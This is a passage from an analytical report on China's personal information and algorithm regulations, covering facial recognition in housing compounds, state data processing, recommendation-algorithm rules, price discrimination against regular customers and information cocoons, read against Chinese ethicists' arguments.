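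If the manager relies on consent, he needs it from each adult and from a parent of each child under 14. A majority vote of the owners is not enough, because one neighbour can't consent for another. He could try to rely on the residents' service contract instead, but he would have to show that scanning is necessary, which would be hard because the cards worked until last month.

China has since made the answer more explicit. In July 2021, a few weeks before the PIPL passed, the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who refuse face scans and ask for another reasonable way into their compound. The facial recognition measures issued by the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, in force since 1 June 2025, extend this protection beyond housing. Organisations may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method achieves the same purpose,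 and they must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. The rule does not apply where the state provides otherwise. Organisations must normally keep face data on the scanning device, and must register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people.

So the woman who objects can demand a card. Gan would presumably approve, since she can come and go without giving up something she wants to keep. But the law gives consent more weight than his theory implies it should have. If 980 residents enrol to save a few seconds, the manager acquires a record of when they come and go, and possibly of their overnight guests. The law limits what he may do with the record and how long he may keep it, but it still lets him see that part of their lives. Yu's point about other people's disclosures also applies. If the camera fails to match a face, the face belongs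 either to a visitor or to one of the only 20 residents who didn't enrol.

The 2025 measures come closest to absolute privacy in a different rule, which forbids facial recognition devices inside hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets, even if a guest consents. But this rule protects intimate life only in certain places and doesn't limit what others can learn about it elsewhere. The same guest gets no comparable protection if someone works out from the compound's records that she is having an affair.

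One likely reason for the scanner is the manager's fear of being sued after a burglary, which neither Gan's theory nor the PIPL addresses. Dou Haiyang (2024), a scholar at CASS's Institute of Law, examines this problem in *侵权责任与隐私权*. When parents, employers, schools or managers are liable for harm that other people cause, they have a reason to watch those people more closely. Dou argues that privacy should therefore help determine how far such liability extends, and that rules on new technology can't do this. On his approach, a court should not hold the manager liable merely because he failed to scan every face.

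### The state's own use of data

The PIPL also applies to state bodies, but on easier terms. An agency doesn't need consent when it processes information to perform its legal duties. Article 34 requires it to act within the powers and procedures set by laws or administrative regulations and to process no more information than its duties require. Article 35 requires it to inform the people concerned, except where this would hinder its work or where confidentiality rules apply. In those cases, people also lose the right to see the information.

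The two English versions differ on how wide the confidentiality exception is. The official one allows an agency not to notify people if the law provides "no requirement" to do so. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Translation*, give a narrower exception that applies where a law or regulation provides that notification is not necessary. The Chinese text supports their reading. Under the official wording, an agency could keep people uninformed whenever the law did not mention notification.

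The penalties for companies and state bodies also differ. A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual turnover. For a state body, the law provides for an order to correct the violation and discipline for the officials responsible.

Legislators did strengthen the law's constitutional basis. Zhang Xiang (2022), a constitutional scholar at Peking University, notes in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* that they added the words "in accordance with the Constitution" in the third draft, with little explanation. He argues that people should have a constitutional right over their personal information that they can assert against the state. But the law's articles on state bodies fall well short of the German conditions, because they don't require a judge's order or a specific danger and don't put any core of private life off limits. China's Criminal Procedure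 Law does require strict approval for covert investigative techniques, but not from a judge.

Gan considers citizens' trust in the state's data processing an important sign that the state really protects their privacy. Trust is a useful sign when people can find out what officials do and complain about it. Otherwise it may show only that people don't know what officials do. Someone who never learns that an agency has read his messages has no reason to trust it less. Yang Jian instead argues that governments and technology companies have a duty to win trust back. Gan's proposal would help, at least if he means to adopt the German conditions along with the German right. If a judge checks secret searches beforehand, citizens have some reason to trust searches they will never hear about.

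## Do China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms meet the ethical objections?

The PIPL mostly governs how organisations obtain and use personal information, while the 2022 Provisions regulate the algorithms that use it. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Provisions jointly with three other government bodies. The rules cover news feeds, search results, shopping pages and the systems that assign orders to delivery riders.

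Neither Duan nor his colleagues at the Institute of Philosophy seem to have published any comment on the 2022 Provisions, so the comparison here is this report's own. Duan made his most relevant objection fourteen years before the rules.

### Compulsive use and design

Duan's 2008 chapter draws on Heidegger's idea that people often escape the burden of choosing their own lives by doing what everyone else does. Heidegger connected addiction with this escape. In his account, the addict sees the world as a supply of things to wish for, and every possibility serves the craving.

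Duan thinks the information industry exploits this weakness, and he compares online games with psychoactive drugs. Drugs manipulate brain chemistry, while games work on "intentionality", the mind's capacity to direct itself at things, and their makers design them to be tempting. The screen also removes the ordinary signs that time is passing. An absorbed player judges time by events in the game and may lose track of time outside it, which Duan thinks is often how addiction starts.

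He wrote this before personalised feeds became common in China, but it suits them well because a feed, unlike a newspaper, has no last page. In 智能社会研究, Wang Shijun reports Kucklick's similar comparison to a modern casino, where the owners plan everything to make gamblers more "productive" while the gamblers feel free.

However, a feed can become compulsive without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers program it to maximise viewing time. It tries different videos and keeps showing whatever holds each person longest, which for some users will be the videos they can't stop watching. Duan's objection still applies, because the company chose the target and profits from the result. But a ban on deliberate temptation wouldn't cover this case, so regulators also need to look at what the program maximises and how it affects people.

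Long use isn't always compulsive. A man who spends his Sunday watching cookery videos may be content. Duan's principle that enjoyment now shouldn't damage a person's capacity to be happy later is a better test than hours of use.

### Fairness, and whether bias is a technical defect

The title of Duan's 2024 paper calls for "responsible" and "accountable" governance of large AI models in finance. In ordinary usage, these are different demands. A bank that tests a lending model carefully before using it acts responsibly, but it may still not be accountable, because a rejected applicant may have no way to get an explanation from someone who has to correct any mistake.

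Lending also shows why algorithmic fairness is hard to define. Suppose a program flags 80 percent of the applicants who would default and 20 percent of those who would repay. It does this equally well in two towns with 1,000 applicants each:

| | Would default | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Second town | 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |

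Reliable borrowers are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both towns, which seems fair. But most flags in the second town are wrong, which seems unfair to the people flagged there. Unless the program predicts almost perfectly, the bank can't give both towns the same risk of a wrong flag and the same share of correct flags, so it has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

Xu Meng, a doctoral student in philosophy at Wuhan University, draws a more sweeping conclusion in *在伦理之前* (2026) ("Before ethics"). He argues that critics blame algorithms for three "innate technical defects" that ethics can't remove:

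- **Dependence on data.** A program that learns from examples is only as good as the examples. A self-driving car trained on motorways will do badly in a city.
- **Bias.** A program can't learn anything without assumptions about which features matter, so it can never be neutral.
- **Opacity.** In a large model, even the developers may be unable to trace how the data led to a result.

Xu Meng concludes that ethicists should accept these defects and deal with their consequences. He favours "envelopment", an idea from the philosopher Scott Robbins, which means restricting where a program operates, what goes into it and what may come out.

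Xu Meng's argument about bias uses the word in two senses. A program needs some assumptions in order to learn, but that doesn't mean it needs to assume that women make worse managers. He lists developers' prejudices as a separate source of bias, and people can do something about those. He also counts trade secrecy among the "ethically neutral" causes of opacity, although a company that keeps its model secret has chosen to do so. And he notes that some researchers now build models that people can interpret from the start, so opacity can sometimes be avoided.

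He is right that no one could follow a rule that required a program to be free of all bias. Envelopment can also help when nobody can repair the model. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, recalls in *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* (2022) that Google's photo service labelled Black people as gorillas. Google couldn't find the cause, so it removed the label, which stopped the insult but left the underlying fault in place.

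But Xu Meng's argument doesn't touch Duan's complaint about compulsive use. No technical limit forces a company to maximise viewing time.

### What the law requires

Article 24 of the PIPL covers automated decision-making in general. Organisations must make such decisions transparently and produce fair results, and they may not give people unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade. If they use automated decisions to push information or advertising, they must also offer a version that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. People can demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects their rights or interests, and can reject it if it was made by a program alone.

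The 2022 Provisions are more specific. The table follows the English text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022):

| Problem | Main duty | Fine in the Provisions themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Users don't know what steers them | Tell users about the recommendations and publish their basic principles, purpose and workings (Article 16) | Yes |
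| Users can't refuse | Offer an option without personal targeting or an off-switch, and let users choose or delete their labels (Article 17) | Yes |
| Compulsive use | Check algorithms regularly, and don't lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8) | Yes |
| Compulsive use by children | Don't use recommendations to lead minors into internet addiction (Article 18) | No |
| Pressure on gig workers | Protect pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set orders, pay and hours (Article 20) | No |
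| Unfair prices | Don't use people's habits or preferences to give them unreasonably different terms (Article 21) | No |

Where the table has "no", officials have to rely on penalties in other laws. Where it has "yes", they normally start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Even the maximum fine, about 14,000 US dollars, would have little effect on a large platform, but suspending updates would have a noticeable one.

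Article 8 answers Duan's objection most directly. It covers a program's results as well as its design, so regular checks could reveal a feed that has become compulsive by accident. But the Provisions don't define addiction or say how to measure it. Xiong doubted that regulators could tell whether a company had really done the checks, because a feed's effects appear only in statistics that cover many people over long periods.

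The rule on gig workers followed a public scandal. In 2020 a magazine article, "Delivery Riders, Stuck in the System", described how delivery algorithms pushed riders into traffic accidents. According to a legal commentary translated by CSIS, an American think tank, the delivery company Meituan responded by replacing its exact predicted delivery times with a flexible period. A rider can't solve this problem by switching off the algorithm, because he would lose the work.

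The earlier version of the rules banned "discriminatory or biased" user labels, but the final Article 10 bans only labels based on unlawful or harmful keywords. The legal commentary defends the change on the grounds that the old wording was broad and vague. This is partly Xu Meng's point too, but the drafters could have listed forbidden grounds, such as ethnicity or disability, instead of dropping the ban.

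The Provisions also apply only to internet information services. A city's policing software appears to fall outside them, though not outside Duan's objections.

### A higher price for a returning customer

Suppose a woman has booked a hotel room through the same travel app every month for three years. This month the app offers her a room for 480 yuan. It offers her brother, who has just opened an account, the same room for the same night at 420 yuan.

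When apps charge loyal customers more, Chinese consumers call it 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". In a 2020 survey that the legal commentary cites, 73 percent of respondents opposed the practice. Xu Meng's defence of algorithms doesn't apply here, since no technical defect forces an app to charge them more.

The woman first has to show that the price difference is unreasonable. If 480 yuan is the normal price and her brother has a new customer's discount, the difference is probably reasonable. China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms allow such discounts for a reasonable period. If 420 yuan is the normal price and the app added 60 because she never compares prices, Article 21 forbids it. However, Article 10 seems to allow the label "doesn't compare prices", which is neither unlawful nor vulgar.

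She then has to find out which of these happened. Two screenshots prove that the prices differed but not why, and the app's operator can attribute the difference to a coupon or a change in demand. She could ask for an explanation, but the PIPL and the Provisions guarantee one only when an algorithm has a major effect on her, and 60 yuan is unlikely to count as one. Switching off personalised recommendations may change which hotels she sees without changing how the app prices them.

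Article 22 requires the app to handle her complaint, and she can also go to the regulator. Article 21 has no fine of its own, but the regulator can use the PIPL, which has much larger penalties. Since July 2024, a consumer protection regulation has forbidden sellers to charge different prices for the same thing under the same conditions without the customer's knowledge. That is an easier test than "unreasonable". If she sues under the PIPL and proves a violation and a loss, the company has to show that it wasn't at fault, but few people would go to court over 60 yuan.

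The law prohibits this kind of price discrimination, but customers will struggle to detect it. A regulator could do so much more easily, for example by opening a few hundred test accounts with different histories and comparing the prices they are offered.

### "Mainstream" values

Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content that supports the social order. Article 11 requires them to display content that fits these values on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. It also calls for human intervention and ways for users to choose.

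There is a reasonable case for some public standard. Every front page ranks content somehow, and a ranking based only on clicks favours whatever is most exciting. A rule that kept fraudulent investment schemes off the front page would help users make their own decisions. Showing people some of the same content could also give them something to discuss outside their own tastes.

But these articles go well beyond protecting users. Wan Xinrong, a Marxism scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, supports the policy in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* and calls it a mode of governing through power. Wan says it aims to lead, manage and control public discourse, and quotes Xi Jinping's call to use mainstream values to steer algorithms and guide public opinion better. In *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, Jiang Junming of Jiangsu University worries that feeds built around users' tastes weaken the official ideology.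 He wants the Party to guide these feeds, and thinks their precise targeting can also spread that ideology more effectively.

Article 14 forbids companies from manipulating rankings to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to steer users toward official values through the content on their front pages. Users can turn off personal targeting, but the Provisions give them no right to turn off the content that Article 11 promotes.

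Duan's 2008 chapter condemns influence that turns people's attention away from the power behind it. By that test, the off-switch and the notice requirement serve users' autonomy. The duty to promote mainstream values doesn't, at least when users can't tell which items appear because of it. Labelling those items would make the influence more transparent, but users still couldn't refuse it.

### How strong is the evidence for information cocoons?

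The evidence that information cocoons are harmful is mixed, though the Chinese debate treats the harm as well known. In *算法中选择的同化与异化*, a review of more than 300 foreign-language papers, Liu Qiang and Zhao Xi found that researchers outside China increasingly thought fears of information cocoons were exaggerated. They also found that by July 2020 a major Chinese database held 405 articles on information cocoons, while the international Web of Science held five. Foreign researchers wrote instead about "echo chambers", where like-minded people reinforce one another, and "filter bubbles", where software hides what a person might disagree with.

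A more recent Chinese study of how information cocoons form, Qu Runze and Xu Jinghong's *解构“信息茧房”* (2026), found that users who saw their apps as highly personalised were more deeply cocooned, especially if they were biased towards views they already held. Users who found the algorithms transparent were less cocooned, partly because they searched more actively for information. The study measured users' beliefs about the algorithms rather than how the algorithms worked, so people who already feel trapped may simply be more likely to blame personalisation.

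In *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, researchers at Tsinghua University combined large-scale data with a model from statistical physics. Their findings suggest that negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, can help users escape these dead ends. If so, a "not interested" button may help users more than an off-switch that few people use.

Article 12 only encourages companies to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. This description follows the official Chinese text, whereas DigiChina's translation mentions "content de-weighting". Given the uncertain evidence, encouragement seems more sensible than a strict quota for variety.

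### How the rules have worked

Xiong tried the off-switches for personalisation in March 2022, as the Provisions took effect. Although he worked in IT, he needed some time to find them in several major apps. When he turned off personalisation on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, its "Select" page showed at most three new items a day. The page kept repeating old answers and included nothing from the site's own list of popular questions.

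Xiong suspected that Zhihu was deliberately making the unpersonalised page worse so that users would turn personalisation back on. His count was rough and covered a single account, and Zhihu may just not have built a decent alternative yet. But Article 17 doesn't require the unpersonalised version to be good. It even lets a company offer a switch that turns recommendations off completely, so a nearly empty page might comply. Xiong proposed requiring apps to ask permission before personalising anything, which would at least stop them from hiding the choice.

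People may not use the switches even when they can find them. In *算法悖论与制度因应* (2022), Xu Ke and Cheng Hua reported a large survey in which Chinese users worried about algorithms but often acted against those worries for the sake of convenience.

From November 2024 to February 2025, the authorities ran a campaign against problems with platforms' algorithms. Several companies changed their apps, as Dou Shicong reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (2025). Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a shopping and lifestyle app, added a similar tool and an "Explore More" button.

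In May 2025 an official at the regulator said that some of the features didn't work well, that the quality of recommended content was low, and that feeds still fell short of what the public expected. The new tools also leave most of the work to users, who may not do it, judging by Xu Ke and Cheng's findings.

Algorithm filing has drawn criticism too. Within ten working days of starting a service, a company that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm type, a self-assessment and other details. By April 2024 companies had filed 940 products that generate or alter content, according to Liu Tianlong (2025), a law student in Chongqing, in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*. Liu makes three main criticisms:

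- The Provisions don't define which services can influence opinion or mobilise people.
- Officials check whether the documents are complete, not whether the algorithm is safe or fair.
- Companies largely decide what the public gets to see.

The second criticism matters most for Duan's objections, because a company could file a compulsive feed correctly and receive a filing number for it. Liu wants strict approval before a service starts, which would turn filing into a licence. But he also argues that filing isn't a licence, partly because licensing would hold back technology. Random inspections of the largest services would avoid this problem.

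In November 2025 the Internet Society of China issued a voluntary standard, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*, which fills some of the gaps. Companies that follow it must give users a convenient off-switch, a choice of interest labels and a "not interested" option. They must also explain why a user can't get a coupon, unless the reason is a trade secret. The standard recommends surveying users to find out whether some get worse offers than others. Such a survey would help the woman with the hotel room more than her screenshots do.

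The standard is weaker on compulsive use. Companies must not push large amounts of near-identical content to get users hooked, but the standard suggests measuring success by the range of content, how well it matches users' interests, and how satisfied they are. A feed could score well on all three even if people use it compulsively. The standard also has no section on the pay, hours or safety of delivery riders and drivers, although companies belonging to Meituan and the ride-hailing firm Didi helped draft it.

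These problems were still on the government's agenda a year later. In November 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that algorithms that optimise only for efficiency may trap ordinary workers in the system (full text of speech, 2026). He also mentioned unfair prices for regular customers, bias that divides society, and information cocoons. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026) summarises his general principle, that technology should expand people's choices and not subordinate people to it.

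Duan could agree with much of this, but Li didn't mention him in the passage on algorithms, and by 2026 these complaints were common in China. Li also didn't say in that passage how the government would better enforce the existing rules. A week later, a Fudan University scholar responded to the speech in *Zhejiang Daily* with *效率之外，算法的伦理之思* (2026). The article advises readers to search for unfamiliar things and slow down before sharing a shocking video, much as Duan had recommended self-management in 2008. But it adds that leaving the public to handle the risks alone would be unfair. It says platforms should explain their rules more clearly and regulators should keep filling the gaps in the regulations.
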